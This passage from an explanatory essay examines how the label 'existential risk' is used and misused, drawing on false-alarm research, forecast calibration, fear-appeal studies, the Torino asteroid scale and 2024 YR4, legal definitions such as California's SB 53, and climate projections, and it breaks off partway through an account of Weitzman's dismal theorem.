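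If the meaning has broadened, listeners learn less from the word. Suppose people call ten hazards existential, and five of them could end humanity. Someone who hears only that a hazard is "existential" should think there is a 50% chance that it could end humanity. If people then start using the word for another 40 lesser problems, the chance falls to 10%. But listeners rarely hear the word on its own. If a speaker says that an engineered virus could kill everybody, it makes little difference that newspapers also call their financial problems existential.

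Researchers could easily test for dilution directly. They could show one group a series of news stories that call budget disputes and company losses existential, and show another group the same stories without the word. Both groups would then read that an unfamiliar hazard is "an existential risk" and estimate how bad it is. If the first group rated the hazard as less severe, that would show that the stories had weakened the word for them.

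### What false alarms do to trust

The evidence on false alarms is much better, because weather services issue thousands of warnings and soon find out whether they were right. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran a laboratory experiment in which students played the manager of a road maintenance company, deciding each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

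A computer program advised most of the students, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salt. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Program recommends salt if the chance of freezing is at least | Warnings | Share that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed | Average trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
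| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

Trust rose slightly as false alarms became rarer, but the students followed the advice more closely at the 20% and 30% settings than at either extreme. They made their worst decisions when the program gave the most false alarms.

The 20% setting produced the best possible advice, even though nearly two-thirds of its warnings were false alarms. We should expect this when a missed warning does five times as much harm as an unnecessary precaution. Price set such a low bar for extinction for the same reason.

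In LeClerc and Joslyn's game, telling the students how likely freezing was helped more than warning them less often. Raising the program's warning threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Giving the chance of freezing along with the advice improved both decisions and compliance. It seemed to raise trust too, but that result was weaker.

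Outside the laboratory, the results conflict. Simmons and Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. A national fall in false alarms over the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. If these figures are right, false alarms lead to deaths, presumably because some people stop taking shelter.

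About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) used 4,162 answers from four surveys that asked residents of the southeastern United States what they do when they get a tornado warning. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county didn't predict whether they took protective action or correlate with the share they believed to be false. But people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

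Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, which people can't misreport, but places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways their model didn't include. Lim and colleagues relied on what people said they did. Their results raise a problem for the usual explanation of the casualty figures, because people who don't know how often their local warnings are wrong can't be reacting to the exact rate. They may still react to a few false alarms they remember.

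In extreme cases, people do stop responding to alarms. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a small town in Washington State where evacuation sirens have repeatedly gone off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody else was coming.

These findings are hard to apply to existential risk. A tornado warning expires within the hour, and everyone can see whether there was a tornado. Nothing that happens soon could refute a claim that a hazard has a 1% chance of ending humanity this century. Warnings of existential risk also come from different people about different hazards, whereas people hear the same siren for every tornado. Listeners might lose trust in one speaker, in scientists generally or in nobody at all, and the weather studies don't show which. The studies are most relevant to people who attach dates to their warnings,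 since those warnings can visibly fail.

### Why a calibrated speaker looks like an alarmist

Asking people to use the word only when their estimates are well calibrated probably won't avoid the problem. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. This standard works well for rain, but even a perfectly calibrated speaker will probably look wrong about existential risks.

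Suppose that she calls 20 hazards existential, and that each really does have a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If the hazards are independent, the chance that none of them does so is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

So there is an 82% chance that people at the end of the century will remember her as someone who raised 20 false alarms, even though she got every probability right.

Now compare her with a sceptic, who gives each hazard a 0.01% chance, and an alarmist, who gives each a 10% chance.

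| Chance given to each of 20 hazards this century | Chance of no catastrophe in a century | Chance of no catastrophe in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (sceptic) | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 1% (calibrated speaker) | 82% | 98% |
| 10% (alarmist) | 12% | 81% |

A century without a catastrophe would be fairly strong evidence against the alarmist, since it is almost seven times as likely if the calibrated speaker is right as it is if the alarmist is right. But it would hardly help us choose between the calibrated speaker and the sceptic. If we initially thought those two equally likely to be right, we would end up only 55% confident in the sceptic. After a decade, which is longer than most public arguments last, we would have little reason to prefer any of the three.

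Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50%, and one forecaster says 50% while another says 0%. If humanity survives, the accurate forecaster gets a penalty of 0.25 and the other gets none. If humanity dies out, the second forecaster should get a penalty of 1, but nobody is left to record it. A forecaster who always says 0% will therefore have the best score anyone can record, however high the risk.

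This doesn't apply to every existential catastrophe. Under a permanent dictatorship, people would still be alive to work out the scores, though the regime might stop them from publishing the results.

We can still check whether such a label is calibrated, but only indirectly. One check is whether the probabilities are consistent with each other. Someone who calls 20 independent hazards existential and gives each a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century is committed to an 88% chance of at least one. If she doesn't believe that, some of her estimates must be too high. We can also check her forecasts of smaller events, such as accidents and outbreaks, although the forecasting tournament described earlier found almost no link between short-range accuracy and views on long-run risks.

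Suppose a hazard counts as an existential risk if it has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity this century. If a writer applies the label to 20 hazards that just meet this standard, the chance that any of them ends humanity this century is about 0.2%. We should expect none of them to do so even if she applied the label correctly every time. To check whether she did, we would need to look at her evidence for each hazard.

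Listeners may also hear a higher probability than the speaker intended. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) found that speakers tended to use "can" for the most extreme outcomes in a range, which are usually improbable, but people took statements about what "can" happen to describe something fairly probable. If the same is true of existential risk, a scientist who says that a pathogen can wipe out humanity may mean that this is barely possible, while her audience hears that it will probably happen. When it doesn't, they may blame her for a prediction she never made. Teigen and Filkuková didn't test the word "existential", but their result is likely to matter because the word usually comes with "could" or "can".

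### Whether it takes attention from other harms

Critics often say that talk of AI extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Price quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics complained that people worried about extinction obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". This complaint would matter even if every warning were accurate, because time and money are limited.

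*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All participants then rated various risks and benefits of AI.

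The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and the third experiment. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. The third experiment found a smaller rise, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If worry were a fixed quantity, concern about present harms should have fallen.

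In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051). In the third experiment, which was larger and used the same question, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and also not significant. The earlier drop was therefore probably chance, though one failed replication can't rule out a small effect.

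In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause the present harms than the catastrophic ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes fairly concludes that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, goes further and says the claim that such discussion distracts from present harms "simply is not true".

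This goes too far, because the complaint is also about how newspapers and legislators divide limited space and time. People can worry more about every problem at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend the same morning on biased hiring software. A survey using five headlines also can't show what several years of coverage would do. To test this part of the complaint, someone would have to track budgets, hearings and news coverage before and after a surge in talk of extinction. Spending more on one problem may not mean spending less on another, since a government alarmed about AI might fund work on both.

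The experiments also compared whole stories rather than individual words. Someone who read about AI escaping human control learned about a particular danger, whether or not the headline called it existential. Reading about the subject therefore doesn't seem to make people worry less about other problems, but we can only infer the same about the label.

### Whether alarm paralyses people

A frightened person may decide that nothing can be done and stop paying attention. If the word "existential" has this effect, even accurate use of it could make people less safe.

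Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly as a way to get people to look after their health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. Each study compared a group that saw a frightening message with a group that saw a less frightening one or none. The frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This modest effect puts the average person who saw the frightening message at about the 61st percentile of the comparison group.

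Some theories predict that fear helps up to a point and then makes people stop listening. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for this in the studies that compared moderate with high levels of fear. They also found no general circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, although results varied widely and the messages had negative effects in some studies.

Frightening messages worked better if they also told people they could do something about the danger. In Wong and Cappella's study of smokers, for example, the effect of a frightening message was close to zero when it included little advice on how to quit, and 0.81 standard deviations when it included more. Leaving out such advice usually weakened a message but didn't make it harmful.

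A smoker can quit and a parent can get a child vaccinated, but it is much less clear what one person can do about nuclear war. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages calling for a single action had larger effects than messages calling for repeated action, and political campaigns usually need people to keep acting. So we should expect a warning about extinction to have less effect than one about smoking, though the studies give no reason to expect it to do harm.

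Some researchers doubt even the health results. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, critics argue that frightening messages make people defensive and work only in very rare cases. The evidence is also better for attitudes than for actions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

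The closest thing to a test of the word "existential" comes from research on climate change, which some newspapers and campaigners now call the "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, showed people news posts that used different terms. The stronger terms didn't make people more engaged with the issue or more willing to support policies, but "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible. Goldwert and colleagues (2024) compared ten terms across 63 countries and found that the choice made no difference to people's willingness to act.

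These experiments suggest that changing one alarming word has very little effect, good or bad. They give little support to the hope that "existential" will rouse the public or to the fear that it will paralyse people. But people already know a lot about climate change, so one word is unlikely to change their minds about it. A label might matter more for a hazard they have never heard of.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that AI campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate extinction to their own lives. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners may well do better with those messages, but a message that fails to get people to act hasn't necessarily paralysed them, because they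 may have carried on as before. To show paralysis, a study would have to find that people who heard about extinction did less than people who heard nothing.

### A bid for exceptional measures

Another objection to the word is that it might be too effective. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde argue that a speaker who calls something an existential threat is claiming both that something valuable, such as a state or a culture, may not survive and that this justifies measures normal politics would not allow. They call this a "securitising move". If the audience accepts it, the issue is "securitised", and governments may be able to act in secret, skip the usual debates or override people's rights.

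On this account, the word can do harm even when it is accurate. Suppose a virus really could end humanity. Saying so might help get laboratories inspected, but it might also help a government ban protests and never lift the ban. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally prefer to handle problems through ordinary politics where possible, because people can then argue about the remedy.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how President Truman and Dean Acheson used the threat of worldwide communism to win support for aid to Greece and Türkiye, and later for the Marshall Plan, which paid to rebuild much of Europe. The tactic worked, but it also helped Senator Joseph McCarthy, whose hunt for communists ruined many lives and reached members of Truman's own administration. The George W. Bush administration later used similar means to win support from both parties for the Iraq War.

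These cases show that people who raise an alarm can't control what others use it for. They don't isolate the effect of the word, and they mix accurate warnings with inflated ones.

The theory fits some uses of "existential" better than others. An astronomer who lists asteroids as an existential risk may only want a telescope, which a legislature can fund through its ordinary budget. But someone who says that a technology is an existential threat and that governments must therefore seize the laboratories is making the move that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe. She may be right, since a few hazards could require faster or harsher action than normal politics allows. She still needs a separate argument for the seizure, because showing that the hazard could end humanity doesn't show that seizing the laboratories would make that outcome less likely.

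## How to word the claim, and which other terms to use

Much of the trouble with "existential" comes from what speakers leave out. Anyone who uses the word can supply the rest by answering five questions:

1. Whose existence is at stake?
2. What is the worst outcome, and would the hazard cause it directly?
3. Over what period?
4. How likely is that outcome, and whose estimate is it?
5. What response does the estimate assume?

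The first two answers determine which term to use, and the other three show whether the danger is large enough to deserve it.

People often skip the first question because they think the answer is obvious. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review of the field, Sundaram and Mani (2025) complain that searches for "existential risk" turn up irrelevant papers about risks to a particular industry.

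The third question needs care when the harm comes long after its cause. According to Convergence Analysis, Ord's estimates for the next hundred years include slow catastrophes whose point of no return falls within the century, even if the worst harm comes later. If something we do in 2080 made extinction in 2400 unavoidable, Ord would count this as a catastrophe of the coming century, but a forecaster asked about extinction by 2100 would not.

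The fifth question is whether the number is the risk with no action, with the expected response or with the best action. These three risks can differ by a factor of a hundred for the same hazard.

### Choosing the term

| Term | Whose existence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | Humanity's | Nobody is left |
| Existential risk | Humanity's, or that of a future worth having | Extinction, or the permanent loss of most of the future's value |
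| Global catastrophic risk | Not necessarily anyone's | Very serious harm worldwide, from which humanity might recover |
| Existential risk factor | Humanity's, indirectly | An existential catastrophe from some other cause becomes more likely |
| Threat to the existence of a named group or state | That group's or state's | It ceases to exist, though humanity may carry on |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" wherever it will do, because it "will be clear to everyone", whereas they consider "existential risk" jargon. This is good advice for most public writing, but only if the estimate covers extinction alone, which Ord's 1 in 6 doesn't.

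For global catastrophic risk, it helps to give a number. *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the UN's disaster agency by Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), sets the threshold at the death of at least 10% of the world's population, though it also counts a recoverable change in humanity's future course. It calls the 10% figure arbitrary and notes that some researchers prefer 25%. Ten per cent is now about 800 million people, or 36 times WHO's estimate of excess deaths from 2020 to 2023.

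When a hazard threatens a particular state or people, the simplest solution is to say which one. "This threatens the existence of Tuvalu" is clearer than "this is an existential threat", which readers could take to mean the end of humanity.

### A vague sentence, rewritten

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* supports a bill to make the American government prepare for disasters. It describes pandemics and climate change as global catastrophic risks, then says that "the U.S. has been slow to respond to these existential threats". It says the probability of some of these events "may be low", without saying how low.

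The easiest repair is to write "global catastrophic risks" both times. If the writer does want to discuss humanity's survival, the passage could read:

> The US government was slow to respond to COVID-19, which did not threaten humanity's survival. But in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that by 2100 some disaster would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 1% chance that by then fewer than 5,000 people would be left. The forecasters took into account the efforts they expected people to make against such disasters.

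This wording is longer and less stirring, but readers can now dispute specifics, such as whether 1% is too high. The figures cover every cause of disaster, so a claim about pandemics alone would need its own estimate.

### A label with numbers behind it

Astronomers rate the hazard from asteroids and comets on the Torino scale, which combines probability and severity in a single number from 0 to 10. They have had to explain the scale to the public several times. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, created it, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999. Rayl (2005) explains in *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* that the level depends on the chance of a collision and the energy of the impact, which astronomers estimate from the object's size, density and speed.

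The table condenses the current wording, from *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*.

| Level | Chance of collision | Damage if it hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Effectively zero, or the object is very small | Rarely any |
| 1–2 | Very or extremely unlikely | Not specified |
| 3 | At least 1% | Local |
| 4 | At least 1% | Regional |
| 5 | Serious but uncertain threat | Regional |
| 6–7 | Serious but uncertain threat | Global catastrophe |
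| 8 | Certain | Local |
| 9 | Certain | Regional |
| 10 | Certain | Global, perhaps ending civilisation as we know it |

The scale also includes advice on who should pay attention and when. At Level 3, the public and officials should take an interest if the encounter is less than ten years away. At Level 6, governments may need contingency plans if the encounter is less than thirty years away. Binzel's original paper, *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, recommended always giving the date of the encounter along with the level.

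Even so, the first version frightened people. It described Level 1 as "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers took this to mean they should keep tracking the object, but Binzel told Rayl that the public thought scientists were trying to find out "if we're going to die". Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, thought the warnings also hurt its credibility. In Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, he complains that the public sees NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next.

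Astronomers therefore published new wording in late 2004, without changing the calculations, and MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* announced it in April 2005. Levels 2 to 4 had been described as "meriting concern" and were now described as "meriting attention by astronomers". Level 1 was now described as a routine discovery. The new text also emphasised that further observations would almost always bring the level down to 0.

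The level combines probability and damage into one number, so anyone deciding whether an asteroid is an existential risk would need to know each separately. A certain collision that would flatten a town is Level 8, while an uncertain threat of global catastrophe is Level 7.

### The asteroid that rose and fell

In early 2025, the scale had its biggest public test in twenty years. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth, and soon found a small chance that it would hit us on 22 December 2032. The estimates below come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the European Space Agency (ESA)'s *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) and NASA's review of the episode, Borzych's *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid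 2024 YR4* (2025).

| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | 0 (NASA), 1 (ESA) |
| 27 January 2025 | Just over 1% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (ESA) | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% (NASA) | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% (NASA) | 1 |
| 24–25 February | 0.004% (NASA), 0.001% (ESA) | 0 |

In December, NASA and ESA rated the asteroid at different levels, although their probabilities were within 20% of each other. Any label with a cut-off can exaggerate a small disagreement, which is a good reason to give the probability as well.

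A sound estimate normally rises and then suddenly falls like this, although it looked as if astronomers had changed their minds. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, and the Earth is somewhere on that line. The chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths, with the Earth still on it, and the chance rises to 3%. When more observations shorten the line again, the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance falls to almost zero. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3% will miss.

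The specialists expected this. While the chance was still below 1%, Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's centre for calculating these orbits, said it might reach 4 or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero". ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact means a 99% chance of a miss.

Officials used agreed thresholds to decide when to act. When the chance of impact reached 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network notified the United Nations, its first such notification outside an exercise. The group of space agencies that plans deflection missions could also have started work then, but it decided to wait for more observations because it would lose little time by waiting. If the asteroid had still looked dangerous when it faded from view that spring, the group could have begun planning at that point.

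2024 YR4 was never an existential risk. It is about 60 metres across, and an impact would have seriously damaged a city or region. Its peak impact probability was higher than the 2.7% that the asteroid Apophis reached in 2004, but Apophis is about 335 metres across and reached Level 4 on the Torino scale. 2024 YR4 still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until NASA and ESA ruled this out on 5 March 2026. It will pass more than 20,000 km from the Moon, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

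### Whether a large asteroid is still an existential risk

People can now deflect some asteroids as well as track them. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. With enough warning, a similar push could make a dangerous asteroid miss the Earth.

A large asteroid would be much harder to move. One 10 km across has about 240,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, and no method proposed so far would deflect one big enough to cause extinction. Deflection also depends on warning time. NASA engineers calculated that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could have inspected 2024 YR4 in time to help plan a deflection, but Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, told Borzych that nobody could yet prepare such a mission so quickly.

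The five questions give a fairly clear answer for asteroids 10 km across. The worst outcome is human extinction, but even with no deflection, Kent's estimate of the risk is at least a hundred times below a threshold of 1 in 10,000 per century. By that threshold, these asteroids weren't an existential risk even before anyone could track or deflect them.

Smaller asteroids are a closer case. Level 10 impacts happen about once in 100,000 years or less often, so the chance of one per century is at most 1 in 1,000. To reach the threshold, at least one in ten of these impacts would have to end humanity or destroy civilisation for good. Nobody knows the real share. If astronomers found 90% of the asteroids that could cause a Level 10 impact and established that none of them will hit us this century, the remaining chance of impact would be at most 1 in 10,000. Every such impact would then have to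 be an existential catastrophe for the hazard to qualify. Tracking can therefore be a good reason to drop the label if it shows that the probability is low.

Predictability could also make people more willing to call a hazard an existential threat. If astronomers found a 10 km asteroid that was certain to hit the Earth in 2060, hardly anyone would hesitate to use the term. If engineers then found a reliable way to deflect it, the expected-response risk would fall, and we could eventually stop calling the asteroid existential.

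### What the words mean in law

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 uses "existential risk" more narrowly than most researchers do. It defines the term as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (quoted in Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*). Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call this an extinction risk, so a permanent dictatorship doesn't count. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale" (ProPublica, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*). Neither definition includes a death toll or a minimum probability.

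The Act was meant to get the government to assess these risks, and a broad definition may be enough for that. The bill as introduced in the U.S. Congress called for estimates covering the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. The resulting assessment, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND, has chapters on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

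Laws that impose duties on companies need more precise limits. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that it requires developers of the most advanced AI systems to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act also covers advanced AI, but uses the term "critical harm". The New York figures below are from the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, which the governor later agreed to sign with amendments.

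| Term | Smallest harm that counts | How likely or foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk (US Act) | Human extinction | Any "potential" |
| Global catastrophic risk (US Act) | Significant harm to civilisation worldwide | No minimum |
| Catastrophic risk (California) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Critical harm (New York, 2025 bill) | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | "Probable consequence" of the developer's activities |

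The California figures come from an analysis for the California State Assembly and from the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The comparison with New York's probability standard comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Under California's SB 53, a risk of 51 deaths is enough to count as a "catastrophic risk", while the UN briefing's threshold for a global catastrophe is about 16 million times higher. A company that reports a catastrophic risk under SB 53 isn't necessarily saying anything about humanity's survival, so a journalist who replaces "catastrophic" with "existential" will mislead readers badly.

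SB 53 also counts a danger as a "catastrophic risk" only if it is foreseeable, so a developer has no duty to assess an unforeseeable danger as one. This is the reverse of the view that a hazard we can foresee shouldn't count as existential. The condition makes sense in a law, since it would be unfair to punish a company for failing to report a danger nobody could have foreseen. But it concerns what we can reasonably demand of a developer, so it gives us no reason to add a similar condition to a definition of how bad an outcome would be.

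### Common errors

Even in official documents, people use "existential risk" to mean the catastrophe itself instead of the chance of it. Stauffer and colleagues, for example, define existential risks as "events" that could cause extinction or the irreversible collapse of society. People make the same mistake when they talk about surviving an existential risk, or give the probability that one will occur. Replacing the term with "chance of catastrophe" makes the error obvious, because "a 1% chance of an existential risk" becomes "a 1% chance of a chance of catastrophe".

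Another error is to say that something "could" end humanity without saying how likely this is. The statement is true whether the chance is one in ten or one in a trillion, and listeners tend to assume that what "can" happen is fairly likely. In 2002, a reporter found NASA's calculations for the asteroid 2002 NT7 and announced that it was on course to hit the Earth on 1 February 2019. Within days, a few more observations ruled this out. A speaker without a good estimate can give a wide range or admit that nobody knows.

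A no-action risk presented as a forecast is harder to spot, because the number may be correct. The usual sign is that "if nothing changes" appears in the study but not in the headline. If the speaker wouldn't bet at those odds, she should also give an estimate that accounts for how people are likely to respond.

People also present a risk factor as if it were the catastrophe. For example, they may call a drought an existential risk because it could lead to a war over water that turns nuclear. To check, we can imagine the drought without the war. If humanity would recover, the drought is a risk factor, and the estimate should include the chance that it leads to nuclear war.

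## Climate change: a foreseen hazard with a disputed worst case

Presidents, judges and the leaders of island states all call climate change existential, though they don't all mean the same thing. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that a conference in Toronto warned as early as 1988 that the ultimate effects of climate change could be "second only to a global nuclear war". Engineers already know how to replace most of the coal, oil and gas that cause it. If a hazard stops being existential once we can foresee and prevent it, climate change should be the clearest example of a hazard that is no longer existential.

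### How people use the label

In the final debate of the 2020 US presidential campaign, Joe Biden called global warming "an existential threat to humanity". Several of his rivals for the Democratic nomination had used similar words. Biden said whose existence was at stake, which many speakers don't, but he didn't say how likely the worst outcome was.

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions" without giving a probability. The judges were advising the UN General Assembly on what states already owe one another under international law, so they weren't using the word "existential" to justify emergency powers.

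Three months later, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a large investor in clean energy, wrote in *Three tough truths about climate* (2025) that climate change "will not lead to humanity's demise" and that people will be able to live and thrive in most places. He pointed out that over ten years the International Energy Agency had cut its forecast of carbon dioxide emissions in 2040 from 50 billion tonnes to 30 billion. He also thought that the "doomsday" view was drawing money away from health and farming in poor countries, where poverty and disease were bigger threats.

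Several climate scientists replied the following week at a briefing, which Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025) transcribes. Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University said that Gates was "not wrong", since she had never seen a paper claiming that climate change would make humanity extinct in this century or the next couple. But she said he was attacking a straw man, because scientists weren't claiming this. Zeke Hausfather of Berkeley Earth added that hardly any problem, including poverty and hunger, could cause extinction, so extinction was "a ridiculously high bar".

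Hayhoe may be right about the scientific papers, but Gates was disputing claims that public figures do make. Biden had told a television audience that humanity's existence was under threat. Gates also rejected the view that climate change will "decimate civilization", and the climate writer Joe Romm answered that it "could well" do so, according to MasterResource, a free-market blog hostile to Romm's view. Some academics agreed with Gates. The geographer Mike Hulme, for example, had long argued against treating climate change as an emergency. In *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, Hulme (2025) calls it a real but relative risk that "is not existential".

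Gates also called climate change "a very important problem" that needs to be solved. Conservative outlets nonetheless used the memo to declare that climate change was over, according to Media Matters' *Ahead of COP30, right-wing media misrepresented Bill Gates' memo*. When a debate is about extinction, people can easily mistake "this won't kill everybody" for "this doesn't matter".

At COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, island leaders made a narrower claim than Biden's. Tuvalu's prime minister, Feleti Teo, called rising seas an existential threat to his country (Anews, *Pacific island nations warn of rising seas, demand more climate financing*, 2026), and the vice president of Seychelles said his country's survival was at stake (Business Standard, *At COP31, leaders of island countries warn of 'life-or-death' crisis*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said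 that "we are in the fight for our lives", which could refer to either claim (Los Angeles Times, *World leaders urge stronger and faster action at U.N. climate talks*, 2026).

### How hot it could get

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates each year how much the world will warm. The table shows its 2026 projections, from the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). All figures are relative to pre-industrial temperatures, and the world has already warmed about 1.4°C.

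| What governments do | Warming |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C by 2100, and possibly more later |
| Carry out their climate pledges, then make similar efforts | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | About 2.1°C |
| Follow the most ambitious path UNEP assessed | A peak of 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century, then about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100 |

The most ambitious path would require governments to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their pledges add up to a cut of only 11% to 15%.

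People have already made the outlook less bad. Projected warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. In 2026 it was still 2.8°C, while the projection based on pledges had risen from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* reports that one co-author of the 2026 report attributed the worse outlook to America's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions.

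Even if we knew future emissions exactly, we wouldn't know how strongly the climate would respond. Scientists measure this response as climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, gives a best estimate of 3°C. It considers 2.5 to 4°C likely (at least a 66% chance) and 2 to 5°C very likely (at least 90%). In Carbon Brief's *DOE factcheck*, a climate modeller explains that some of the newest climate models don't match past warming well and that the IPCC takes this into account. Kemp and colleagues cite the IPCC for an 18% chance that sensitivity is above 4.5°C, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's own ranges.

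An emissions scenario close to current policies gives a rough idea of the chance of extreme warming. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, consider it a more plausible high-end case than the ones researchers often use. The IPCC's very likely range for warming under this scenario is 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100. If the uncertainty followed a bell curve, the chance of exceeding 3°C would be about a third, 4°C about 1 in 400, and 5°C less than one in a million. A distribution with a fatter tail would hardly change the chance of exceeding 3°C, but it could make the chance of exceeding 5°C thousands of times larger.

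### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that these improbable extremes could outweigh everything else when we decide how much to spend on climate policy. The reasoning behind his "dismal theorem" goes roughly like this:

1. We have to estimate from limited data how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The true spread may be larger than it looks, and once we allow for that, even a bell curve turns into a distribution with a fat tail. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes it thin.
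2. Each further degree of warming reduces consumption by some percentage, so extreme warming leaves people with almost nothing.
3. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Economists often write its worth as C^(−η), where C is consumption as a share of its normal level and η measures how fast the worth rises as people get poorer. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people living on a tenth of their normal consumption.
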